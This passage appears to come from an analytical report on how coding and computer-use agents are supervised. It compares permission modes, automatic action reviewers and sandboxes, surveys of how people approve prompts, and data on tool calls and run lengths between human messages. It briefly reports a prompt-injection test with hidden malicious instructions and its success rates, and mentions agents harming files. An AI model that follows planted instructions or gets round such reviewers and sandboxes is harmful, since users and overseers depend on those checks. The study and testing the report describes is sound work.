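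The old default distorted the count in the opposite direction, because people who don't care are counted under whichever setting is the default. Before August, people generally had to turn the prompts off themselves, so the share who had done so was a rough lower limit on how many preferred to work without them. Since the change, the share in Manual mode is a rough lower limit on how many want the prompts, because people now have to act to keep them.

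The limits are rough partly because users are not the only ones who choose their settings. Garner Health, a healthcare company, used company-controlled settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. One such decision can affect the statistics as much as 550 individual ones. Anthropic also made auto mode cheaper from 7 August, when it stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the extra text the classifier processes. On 23 September it made auto mode more visible by adding a recommendation to Claude Code's `/insights` report, with an estimate of how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled.

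Software errors can also affect the figures. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists a fix in version 2.1.251 for new installations whose first session started in Manual mode instead of auto mode. Until they updated, some new users appeared to have chosen Manual mode when they hadn't chosen a mode at all. The release of 29 September made some scripted sessions start in auto mode as well, so a total that combines scripted and interactive sessions would probably jump again then.

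Several figures would still be evidence of what users want. The most useful is probably the share of sessions that start in bypass mode, because bypass mode has never been the default and someone has to turn it on. Changes in that share could also help show whether users were tired of approval prompts or trusted the agent to run unchecked. If many people left bypass mode once auto mode was easy to choose, they had mostly wanted fewer interruptions and did not mind an automatic check. A share that stayed near 25% would be harder to interpret, since people who had saved bypass mode as their default kept it unless they accepted the offer to switch.

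The share of people who go back to Manual mode would be informative for the same reason, particularly if they save it as their default. The answers to the one-time offer would also be informative, as long as they are counted as a share of the people who saw it. Only people who had already set another default saw the offer, so the result would not apply to users in general, and the wording of an offer can sway the answer. New ask rules, which force a prompt for a particular kind of command, would show where people still want to decide themselves.

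Because the rollout was staggered, an analyst could estimate the effect of the default. From 14 August to 25 September, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, while Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API (the interface for developers) still had to opt in. The estimate would be the change in auto mode's share in the first group over those weeks minus the change in the second. Enterprise customers have administrators and do different work, so auto mode's share would differ between the groups anyway, but comparing the changes removes differences that stay constant. The estimate would still include the effects of the free classifier and the offer to switch, which arrived at almost the same time.

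Anthropic does not appear to have published such a comparison, or any share of users or sessions in auto mode since August. Its October update announced the next stage of the rollout without saying how many people had stayed in auto mode after the first. The August announcement gives two figures that readers could mistake for adoption rates. At Gusto, the classifier had blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which shows that the company was using auto mode but not how widely. Among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This figure measures output and is unrelated to the 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode. The latest public figures on how often people turn approval off therefore date from June 2026, when Manual mode was still the default.

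## Permission settings in other coding agents and in computer-use agents

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves every change, and the auth.ts repair brings up three prompts. With the settings OpenAI recommends for projects under version control, Codex would make the same repair without any prompts, as long as the tests don't need the internet. Codex runs edits and commands inside a sandbox and prompts the user only when the agent needs to leave it. Neither user has turned anything off, so a percentage of sessions "with approval on" means little unless the reader knows which actions need approval in that product.

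### Approval settings in other coding agents

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works in VS Code and on the command line, and Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent. The table follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026 and Cursor's *Run Modes* as of November 2026. The Copilot row combines Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* with an April 2026 release note from GitHub. The Gemini CLI row comes from *YOLO Mode*, a blog post by the container software company Docker.

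| Agent and setting | What runs without asking | What checks remain | Default? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Codex, Auto | Reads, plus edits and commands in the working folder | Sandbox; a prompt to leave it or use the network | Recommended for version-controlled folders |
| Codex, read-only | Reads | A prompt for edits, commands and network access | Recommended for other folders |
| Codex, Auto-review | Same as Auto | Sandbox; a second agent answers most prompts | No |
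| Codex, Full Access | Everything | No sandbox and no approvals | No |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Calls on the user's allowlist; shell commands that fit the sandbox | A classifier reviews other calls | Recommended default |
| Cursor, Allowlist | Calls on the allowlist; sandboxed commands if the sandbox is on | A prompt for the rest | No |
| Cursor, Run Everything | Every tool call | Separate protections for browser tools, deletions and outside files can still bring a prompt | No |
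| Copilot, Default Approvals | Whatever the user's settings allow | A prompt where the settings require one | Yes |
| Copilot, Bypass Approvals | Every tool call | The agent still stops for questions it cannot work around | No |
| Copilot, Autopilot | Every tool call | The agent approves its own actions until the task is complete | No |
| Gemini CLI, `--yolo` | Every action | Any isolation the user has set up | No |

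Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approval prompts. Setting `--ask-for-approval never` turns prompts off, but the agent may be limited to reading files or have full access with no sandbox, depending on the sandbox setting. Counting everyone who uses `never` would therefore group the most cautious users with the least cautious. Older settings files may also contain `untrusted`, a strict policy that OpenAI has since retired, according to Inventive HQ's *How to configure sandbox modes*.

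OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When the agent needs to leave the sandbox, Codex sends the request to a second agent, which approves or denies it and gives a reason. After a denial, the first agent has to find a safer route or ask the user. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it doesn't change the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer prompts for only the other 720 (7.2%). The automatic reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven, and after three of the seven denials the agent stopped to ask the user. These ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is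 set up.

Claude Code's classifier covers a larger share of the agent's work because it reviews most shell commands, whether or not they would stay inside a sandbox. Block rates for the two systems therefore have different denominators, so a lower rate in one does not mean its agent behaves better.

Cursor made Auto-review the recommended default on 29 May 2026, eleven weeks before Anthropic began doing the same with auto mode. Cursor first checks whether a call is on the allowlist, then whether a shell command can run in the sandbox, and sends the remaining calls to the classifier. In its forum announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor describes the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

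A week before that change, Cursor closed its Ask Every Time mode to new users, who can get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty. A count of people in Allowlist mode therefore includes some who approve every call and others whose lists cover nearly everything they do. Some users may not have chosen the mode recorded for them. In *Run mode not respected*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user described accepting one command and finding that Cursor had switched the global setting away from Allowlist, because the prompt contained a ticked box for Auto-review. One report does not show how often this happened, but an analyst who sees a jump in Auto-review use should check for it.

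Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each runs on its own machine. Counting them with local sessions would raise the share of sessions without approval prompts, even though the cloud sessions don't expose users' own computers.

Copilot's Bypass Approvals and Autopilot settings both let every tool call through. Under Bypass Approvals, the agent still waits when it needs an answer to continue, while under Autopilot it keeps going until it has finished. Switching from Bypass Approvals to Autopilot may therefore lengthen runs without removing any permission prompts.

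Employers also affect Copilot's figures. An organisation can set the level at which new sessions start, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Since June 2026 administrators have also been able to forbid bypassing altogether, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). A low bypass share among corporate users could therefore reflect company policy more than individual programmers' caution. The meaning of "sandboxed" also varies between agents. Copilot's sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, while Codex's blocks them.

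### Agents that operate a browser or desktop

*How Agents Ask for Permission* reports walkthroughs from May and June 2026 of a remote browser, a desktop agent and chatbots connected to a user's accounts. The chatbots belong in the comparison because they can do some of what a browser agent does, such as sending an email, through labelled tools instead of clicks.

| Agent | What runs without asking | What checks remain | Default? |
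| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| ChatGPT agent mode (remote browser) | Browser actions, including opening Gmail | None that the user can set | The only option found |
| ChatGPT chat mode (connected accounts) | Actions that need no permission | A prompt every time for the rest | The only option found |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Actions covered by a permission already given in that task | A prompt for new permissions | Yes |
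| Claude chatbot (connected accounts) | Actions set to "Always allow", and some set to "Needs approval" | A prompt or an automatic review | Prompts by default |

ChatGPT was therefore at both extremes. In chat mode, users had to approve every email and could not do so in advance, but in agent mode it opened Gmail in its remote browser without offering any permission setting. Cowork asked often, but a user who had given it access to a folder could not revoke that access during the task. Anthropic's October change to the default setting applied to most Claude apps, so its users may now see fewer prompts than in these walkthroughs.

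The program around an agent can require confirmation before a purchase, a message or a login, so that the agent cannot proceed without an answer. If the developer has only trained the model to ask, confirmation depends on the model recognising when it should. Trębacz and colleagues point out that Codex's model is trained to follow policy even in Full Access mode, where nothing on the computer enforces the limits. A browser agent without permission settings relies on its model in the same way.

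Some products still require a person to approve this kind of work even when another model handles other approvals. Under Codex's Auto-review, requests to use an app through Computer Use, which operates desktop programs, still go to the person, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI also requires approval for any call to a connected service that is labeled "destructive". Cursor has a setting that stops its agent from using browser tools automatically.

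### Why a click is harder to check than an edit

Clicks can be harder for a permission system to check than file edits. A file edit reaches the system as text that includes the file's location and the proposed change, so the system can tell whether the file is inside the project and show the person exactly what will change. A click may reach it only as a position on the screen. Whether that click opens a menu or places an order depends on what the page displays at that moment, so the system has to interpret a screenshot, and the page may change before the agent clicks.

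An agent booking a train ticket might click "Continue" once to choose a seat, again to enter a name, and a third time to pay. A rule about clicking "Continue" must either allow the payment or stop the booking at the first page. If the railway offered a tool called `buy_ticket`, the program could require approval for that call alone, provided the tool's label was accurate.

Edits are also easier to undo if the project is under version control, which is probably why OpenAI recommends read-only mode for folders without it. Undoing a ticket purchase depends on the railway's refund policy, and no one can take back a message the recipient has read. Logging out ends a login, but until then a single approval may let the agent do anything the account allows.

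Shell commands fall in between. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and attributes 31 partly to approval prompts that did not show what a command would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the file contains.

Tests with hidden malicious instructions also suggest that results from text tools do not carry over to browser work. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to plant such instructions in material that Codex and Claude Code agents read. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each model, and success rates differed between tasks with text results and tasks with browser screenshots. Across both kinds of task, attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode and 5.83% under Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs used its own browser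 connection without the safeguards built into either company's browser extension, so the rates do not describe the products people install.

### What OpenAI has reported about its own staff

In their April 2026 article, Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review accounts for a majority of Codex Desktop token usage within OpenAI. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so this is a share of the text processed. The share of employees who use Auto-review could well be below half, because people are likely to choose it for long unattended tasks, which use a lot of tokens. For example, if 20% of employees used Auto-review and each used five times as many tokens as a colleague who didn't, they would account for 56% of the total.

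The same article describes "a sizable minority" of internal users who let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox, but it gives no number. One employee had a rule that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets Codex start a second copy of itself with no restrictions. These users work at the company that makes the agent, yet their rules defeated its protections. This fits Anthropic's 43% figure for interpreter rules and suggests that ignorance of the risk is only part of the explanation.

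### What surveys add

Two academic surveys from 2026 cover how users of several products deal with permission prompts, not how often they turn the prompts off.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for any single type was lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

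Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This result gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will make people read prompts, though it does not show that hearing about incidents makes them careless.

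Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. On a question closer to the choice of a permission mode, 22.4% said they refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. The other 77.6% did not necessarily grant it, since they could have left that answer unticked for other reasons.

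The gap between 64% and 20.6% comes mostly from the wording. Wu and colleagues count anyone who often skips close review for at least one type of action, whereas Salerno and colleagues asked about approving by default. The shares for single types of action, 21% to 36%, are much closer to Salerno and colleagues' results. Both surveys probably understate the habit, since few people like to call themselves careless.

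The second survey also left out some of the people most relevant to a study of auto-approve. Anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission skipped the permission questions, and eight respondents dropped out at that point. Some of these eight may have used an agent that someone else had set to run without prompts.

Neither sample represents programmers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing rushed, duplicate and otherwise unusable ones. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, and over half of their survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between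 activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. The choice of respondents could therefore affect the average more than the choice of activities.

### What public settings files add

In January, the security vendor UpGuard (2026) published the largest study of settings files, covering 18,470 Claude Code files from public GitHub projects. Of these, 22.2% let the agent run `rm`, the deletion command, without a prompt, and 19.7% let it upload changes with `git push`. Rules for Python appeared in 14.5%, rules for Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) in 14.4%, and rules for the Bash shell in 2.6%. Only 1.1% contained any deny rule.

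UpGuard's February press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), goes well beyond this. The study counted files, not developers, and a developer with six public projects may have six of them. "Unrestricted" is also too strong for a rule that covers only deletion or uploads. Rules for Python, Node.js and Bash come close to unrestricted access, and between 14.5% and 31.5% of files contain at least one, depending on how much the rules overlap. One in five is within that range, but the published percentages are not enough to confirm it.

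Developers normally keep these files out of shared projects because the rules apply only to their own machine. People who published theirs by accident may be less careful than most, or may have been working on hobby projects with little to lose. It is hard to guess which way this biases the sample.

UpGuard's 14.5% for Python and Anthropic's 43% for interpreters can both be right. UpGuard counted files, while Anthropic counted people, five months later in June, and included other interpreters besides Python. If someone has ten project files and a Python rule in only one, that person counts toward Anthropic's percentage, but only one of the ten files counts toward UpGuard's.

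*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found a much lower figure, with fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent files in public GitHub projects declaring any permission limits. Madatha works for an IT services firm and proposes a system for managing agent settings. Many such files contain written instructions, such as a project's coding conventions, and a developer would set permissions elsewhere, so the result does not mean that 99% of these projects let agents act freely. The search program, which Madatha calls fragile, also found only 31 genuine examples.

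*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests that such files would be better used to compare projects whose settings grant a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise agents closely.

Incident reports don't measure how often people use auto-approval either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that auto-approval contributed to 80 of its 290 reports, or 28%. The similarity between this figure and the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode doesn't show that bypassing adds almost no risk, because the reports cover several products, people choose which accidents to report, and many reports may not mention the mode.

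### How far the Claude Code figures carry

Both academic surveys cite Anthropic's data on Claude Code when they discuss usage records on approvals. Cursor's documentation describes its modes but does not give the share of users or sessions in each, and OpenAI's published share covers only its own employees. The surveys include users of Copilot, Codex and Cursor, but most respondents in Wu and colleagues' sample used several agents, so their answers cannot be attributed to one product.

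The 25% bypass share for Claude Code is a poor estimate of the share in other agents. Manual mode was still Claude Code's default in June, so users who disliked frequent prompts had a strong reason to bypass them. Codex users on the Auto preset could already do most of their work without a prompt, so they had less to gain from Full Access. A lower bypass rate in Codex would therefore not show that its users were more cautious, and a similar rate would suggest that they were less cautious.

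None of these usage figures measures how often people let an agent operate a browser or desktop without asking. Programmers' habits may not predict this, because programmers often have version control and a sandbox to fall back on. They may be stricter about personal data, since 58.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. But many useful browser tasks require that access, and people who want the task done may accept a risk they rejected in a survey.

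## How many tool calls agents make between human messages

Permission settings determine whether an agent may act without asking, but not how much it does between human messages. Counting the tool calls it makes in that interval measures this more directly. Published counts range from a median of two to an average of 21, mostly because analysts counted different things.

### Anthropic's own engineers

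*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts that the company's staff produced in February and August 2025. The longest chain of consecutive tool calls in a transcript averaged 9.8 calls in February and 21.2 in August, a rise of 116%. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1 over the same period.

The article's summary overstates how much Claude Code does between human messages by describing it as completing about 10 actions before needing human input in February and around 20 in August. Each transcript contributes only its longest chain of tool calls to these figures. If an engineer's four messages set off 1, 3, 8 and 28 calls, the longest chain is 28 but the average is 10.

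The fall in human turns does not easily explain why the longest chain of tool calls more than doubled. A transcript with fewer turns has fewer chances to include a long chain, which should have lowered the figure. Engineers may have begun putting several requests into one message, which would make chains longer without adding work. But spreading the same number of calls over 4.1 turns instead of 6.2 would lengthen the average chain by only about 51%, though the longest chain need not grow at the same rate as the average.

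The engineers' work also shifted toward implementing new features, which went from 14.3% of transcripts to 36.9%. If this shift alone explained the rise, the longest chain would have to average about 53 calls in feature transcripts and fewer than three in all others, in both periods. That seems implausible, so chains probably grew within the same kind of work too. This may be partly because engineers set harder tasks, since Anthropic's estimate of average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

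These figures describe early adopters at the company that makes the product. Two months of data are too few to show whether the rise was steady or came with a particular model.

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The first study reported 4.1 human turns for August, so Anthropic presumably counted different events or selected different sessions, and the two results can't be joined into a single decline from 6.2 to 3.3. Taken separately, human turns fell by about a third over six months in the first study, and interventions fell by 39% over four months in the second.

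Interventions per session can also fall because each session covers fewer tasks. An engineer who used to handle three tasks in one long session, and now opens a separate session for each, will intervene less often per session while giving the same amount of guidance overall.

### Claude Code users in general

The best figures for ordinary users come from Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. After each prompt, Claude took around ten actions and wrote about 2,400 words on average.

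About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, according to a footnote by Anthropic. About 1 in 270 averaged more than 200, and about 1 in 2,300 averaged more than 500. In a sample of 400,000 sessions, that is roughly 8,000, 1,500 and 170 sessions. Because these are averages over whole sessions, probably well over 2% of sessions had at least one prompt that led to more than 100 actions.

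The average of ten actions per prompt may well be a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values. The article's graph of actions by expertise uses geometric means, and the shares in the footnote fit a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) centred on ten fairly well. On that curve, half of all sessions would average fewer than ten actions per prompt, but the ordinary mean across sessions would be about 19. Although this is only an inference from the published shares, multiplying ten by a number of prompts to estimate total agent activity may give a figure that is much too low.

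Anthropic also used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session, sort them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to about eight actions in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, compared with about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

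Delegating the planning does not necessarily double the length of a chain. Anthropic selected one group by execution decisions and the other by planning decisions, so the two aren't opposite ends of one scale. Long chains could also themselves reduce the user's share of decisions, even if users delegated in the same way. An agent that takes 30 actions has to choose more files and commands than one that takes three, and the classifier counts those choices as Claude's execution decisions.

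The difference between novices and experts is larger. A prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom.

Much of that gap disappears once the researchers adjust for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the scale then goes with 9% more actions. Novice and expert are four steps apart, so the adjusted gap is:

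1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41

After adjustment, an expert's prompt sets off an estimated 41% more actions than a novice's, compared with 140% more in the raw figures. If a novice's prompt sets off five actions, an expert's sets off about seven by the adjusted estimate and 12 by the raw one. The raw figure is more useful for predicting how many actions an expert's prompt will set off, while the adjusted figure is closer to what would happen if a novice and an expert brought the same task. But the adjustment may remove part of the effect of expertise if experts get longer chains because they know enough to attempt more valuable work.

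The main article gives only one figure for actions per prompt, covering all seven months from October to April, so the study doesn't establish whether chains grew over that time. Anthropic does report that debugging fell from 33% to 19% of sessions over the same period and that the estimated value of the average task rose 27%. The rise in task value might suggest longer chains, but more capable models may also need fewer actions for the same task.

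### Recounting from public logs

SWE-chat's logs are public, so the tool calls between human messages can be counted independently. Entire.io's logging tool saves each transcript on a separate branch of the developer's project, with links to the code changes that followed. To build SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford search GitHub for public projects with such branches and download the transcripts. They keep only projects whose licences allow redistribution, and remove personal details and passwords before release.

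By September 2026 SWE-chat held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects. About 69% came from Claude Code and most of the rest from seven other agents. The sessions contain 1,996,558 tool calls and a little over 229,000 user prompts:

1,996,558 ÷ 229,000 ≈ 8.7 tool calls per prompt

The tool calls include 8,601 uses of a tool that asks the user a question. If every answer counted as a human message, the ratio of tool calls to human messages would drop slightly, to 8.4.

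Messages that no person wrote are a bigger problem. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds agent tests from logs of real use, separates what people typed from what the program around the agent inserted under the user's name, such as reminders and skill instructions. Its Claude Code sessions average 52.4 tool calls and 7.8 input messages, but users wrote only 5.8 of them. Counting only the messages users wrote raises the ratio from 6.7 tool calls per message to 9.0. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that also starts runs on a schedule, the same correction raises it from 2.1 to 6.7.

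SWE-chat's prompts appear to include some messages that users didn't write, because Baumann and colleagues had to filter out inserted messages before sorting prompts by topic. If users wrote about 75% of the prompts, as in *TraceDance*'s Claude Code sessions, SWE-chat's ratio would be closer to 11.7 tool calls per human message. A range of about 8 to 12 therefore reflects the uncertainty better than 8.7 alone.

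The ratio also gives long sessions a lot of weight. SWE-chat averages almost 13 prompts per session, whereas *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found a median of five user messages in Claude Code sessions, using an earlier release of SWE-chat combined with other logs. A minority of very long sessions must supply many of the prompts, so the habits of the people who ran them have a large effect on the ratio.

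SWE-chat also leaves out private company work and sessions whose output the developer discarded entirely. Leaving out the discarded sessions could make the ratio too high or too low, since the agent in them might have gone wrong within a few calls or worked for hours on something useless.

The roughly 16% of sessions from Entire.io's own project are less worrying for this figure. If they also contain 16% of the prompts, and Entire.io's developers get twice as many calls per prompt as everyone else, the ratio for everyone else would be 7.5 instead of 8.7.

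An average of nine or ten tool calls per request can be far above the number for a typical request. *TraceLab*, which uses logs that the University of Washington researchers collected from their own use of Claude Code and Codex, reports a mean of 10.8 calls per request but a median of two. At least a quarter of requests led to no calls, as can happen when the agent can answer a question from what it has already read. About one in ten led to 30 or more, and one in a hundred led to 113 or more.

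*TraceLab*'s totals for the same logs work out to about 7 calls per request in Claude Code and 16 in Codex. Codex's frequent `write_stdin` calls explain part of the gap, and without them its figure would be about 12. The remaining difference could reflect the tasks, the models or the people, since only some of the 43 users worked with both products.

All these figures describe work in which a person keeps returning to the conversation. *AgentLogs* (2026) instead covers cloud agents on GitHub, which work on a remote machine after someone assigns them a task. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs. The dataset averages 45.6 tool calls per session, slightly below the 52.4 in *TraceDance*'s Claude Code sessions. But the Claude Code calls are spread over about six human messages, while a cloud session usually begins with one assignment and may get no further input until it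 ends.

The average of ten in Anthropic's June study doesn't cover the comparable sessions on Claude Code, in which a person or a script sends one prompt from the command line and collects the result.

### Step limits in business agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, most commonly for finance, technology and corporate services, between July and October 2025. They focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent can run at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five.

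These limits are mostly the developers' choice. Pan and colleagues interviewed people at 20 organisations, and in 16 of them the agent followed a workflow its developers had set in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order. Only one of the 20 organisations let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with strict automated tests. Interviewees said they limited steps because problems were complex, planning was unpredictable and responses had to be quick.

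With 60 answers, the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The sample is also not random, because the researchers found respondents through events at Berkeley, an online course and professional networks. Each system counts once, whether it has a few hundred users or more than a million a day, so the 68% is a share of systems, not of agent activity.

A step in this survey isn't necessarily a tool call either. In *TraceLab*, a step is one model reply plus any tool calls it makes, with an average of 1.2 calls per step. In a fixed workflow, a developer might count a whole stage as one step, even if the agent looks up several documents in that stage.

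### Why the figures do not form a trend

| Whose agents | Period | What the figure measures | Result |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Anthropic staff | February and August 2025 | Longest chain in each transcript, averaged | 9.8 and 21.2 calls |
| Organisations in 26 fields | July to October 2025 | Steps an agent can run before a person intervenes | At most 10 in 68% of systems |
| Claude Code users | October 2025 to April 2026 | Actions per prompt | About 10 |
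| University of Washington researchers | September 2025 to June 2026 | Calls per request | Mean 10.8, median 2 |
| Developers in SWE-chat | Up to September 2026 | All calls divided by all prompts | 8.7 |

Someone who plotted 9.8, 21.2, 10 and 8.7 by date would conclude that agents became twice as independent in six months and then lost all of the gain. A simple calculation shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose the number of calls per prompt follows an exponential distribution, in which short chains are common and long ones rare, with a mean of ten. In a session with four prompts, the expected length of the longest chain is:

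10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 20.8

That is almost exactly the August 2025 figure for Anthropic's staff, whose transcripts had about four human turns each. The staff's longest chain of 21 and the later users' mean of ten could therefore reflect the same behaviour. For February, when transcripts had about six turns each, the same method gives a mean of about four from a longest chain of 9.8. Real chains vary more in length than this distribution assumes, so the staff's true means were probably lower than these estimates in both months.

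The survey's step limits aren't comparable to mean calls per prompt, because a limit only sets a maximum. An agent with a limit of ten may normally finish in three steps, and a developer could raise the limit to 50 without changing any run. A mean of ten calls per prompt has to include some chains much longer than ten if many are shorter.

The figures support a trend only at Anthropic, where agents probably did more between human messages over the course of 2025. Among its staff, the longest chains of tool calls grew and human turns became fewer between February and August, and interventions per session fell between August and December. Each comparison appears to use the same measure at both ends, but it's unclear how much of the change came from better models and how much from engineers learning to write fuller instructions.

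The evidence for 2026 is weaker because it measures tool calls per session, which also rise when people send more messages. SWE-chat's first release, in April, had more than 355,000 tool calls in about 6,000 sessions, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, or roughly 59 per session. The September release has about 111 per session. The mix of sessions also changed a great deal between the releases. Claude Code's share fell from 85% to 69%, and the number of projects more than tripled. Because the transcripts are public, an analyst could calculate calls per prompt for each month for a single agent, using only projects that appear throughout and only messages that people wrote. A rise in that figure would be much better evidence that agents are doing more between messages.

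## How many minutes agents run between human messages

Most runs end within a minute. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that the median Claude Code run lasted about 45 seconds, and that the median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. Two other 2026 Claude Code datasets have medians of about 20 seconds and one minute. Claims that agents now work alone for much longer are based almost entirely on the longest 0.1% of runs.

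| Claude Code data | Median | Other percentiles | 99.9th percentile |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to February 2026 | About 45 seconds | Nearly all below the 99th roughly stable | From under 25 to over 45 minutes, then slightly lower |
| Baumann and colleagues, January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 90th: under 1.5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 95th: 8 minutes; 99th: 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

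### Anthropic's longest runs

In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of run length between human messages rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, an increase of roughly 20% a month. A typical session has about four runs, so about one session in 250 has a run at least this long.

The figure fell slightly after mid-January. Elsewhere in the study Anthropic gives it as about 42 minutes, presumably its level by February. Anthropic suspects that the doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. It expects that both contributed to the drop, along with causes it has not identified.

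If hobby projects over the late-December holidays made the longest runs longer, part of the climb to 45 minutes was seasonal, and comparing September with early January exaggerates the lasting change. The rise from September to the later figure of 42 minutes is about 70% over nearly five months.

Fewer than one run in a thousand reached 25 minutes in September, and the wording of Anthropic's study suggests that run lengths include time spent waiting at a permission prompt. If so, this starting figure is surprisingly low, because people go to lunch and leave prompts unanswered, probably at least once in 250 sessions. Perhaps users answer prompts faster than one would guess, or perhaps Anthropic's method excludes some of the waiting.

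### The argument from smooth growth

Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile of run length rose smoothly across model releases. It argues that run length should have jumped sharply with each release if it depended only on what models can do. The smooth rise suggests that other factors also contributed, such as experienced users trusting the agent more, people setting it harder tasks, and improvements to Claude Code itself. Anthropic concludes that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

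The prediction of sharp jumps is doubtful, because it assumes that people switch to a new model at once and immediately give it longer work. Suppose each release eventually adds ten minutes to the longest runs, but people take eight weeks to adopt the model and find out what it can do. If releases come eight weeks apart, the curve climbs by 1.25 minutes a week with no visible step, even though better models cause all of the growth. (Anthropic plots a seven-day average, which would spread a sudden jump over only a week, so the smoothing is not the problem.)

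Anthropic notes that a better model can also finish the same job faster. A new model might therefore shorten runs on existing tasks while leading people to assign longer ones, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

It is better to test each model separately, because if growing trust lengthens runs, they should get longer even while people stay on the same model. Jellyfish Research separated run lengths by model, using telemetry from companies that use its analytics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile run length stayed around 70 to 100 minutes for two months, which doesn't support the trust explanation. For Opus 4.7, it started lower, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 minutes by late April.

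The data show a temporary spike in run length and no lasting increase, since 90 minutes is within the range for Opus 4.6. Jellyfish Research nonetheless concludes that new models are increasing how long agents can run. The first people to try a new model probably have the most ambitious jobs, which alone could produce a spike. The spike came some time after the model first appeared in the data, which fits Jellyfish Research's suggestion that users need time to explore what a new model can do.

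The AI newsletter Latent Space read Anthropic's chart as showing a dip when the user base doubled and a rebound when Opus 4.6 was released. The rebound would be a release effect in a series that Anthropic calls smooth. However, Anthropic's text mentions only the decline, and the dip and rebound would both have to fit into the five weeks before publication, so this reading deserves little weight.

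Anthropic is probably right that capability was not the only cause, since run length also depends on which tasks people choose and how long the agent waits for tools. The smoothness of the curve adds little evidence for this, and it does not show how much more autonomy the models could have handled. Anthropic could learn more by following the same users on the same model for several months.

### Public logs and a vendor's telemetry

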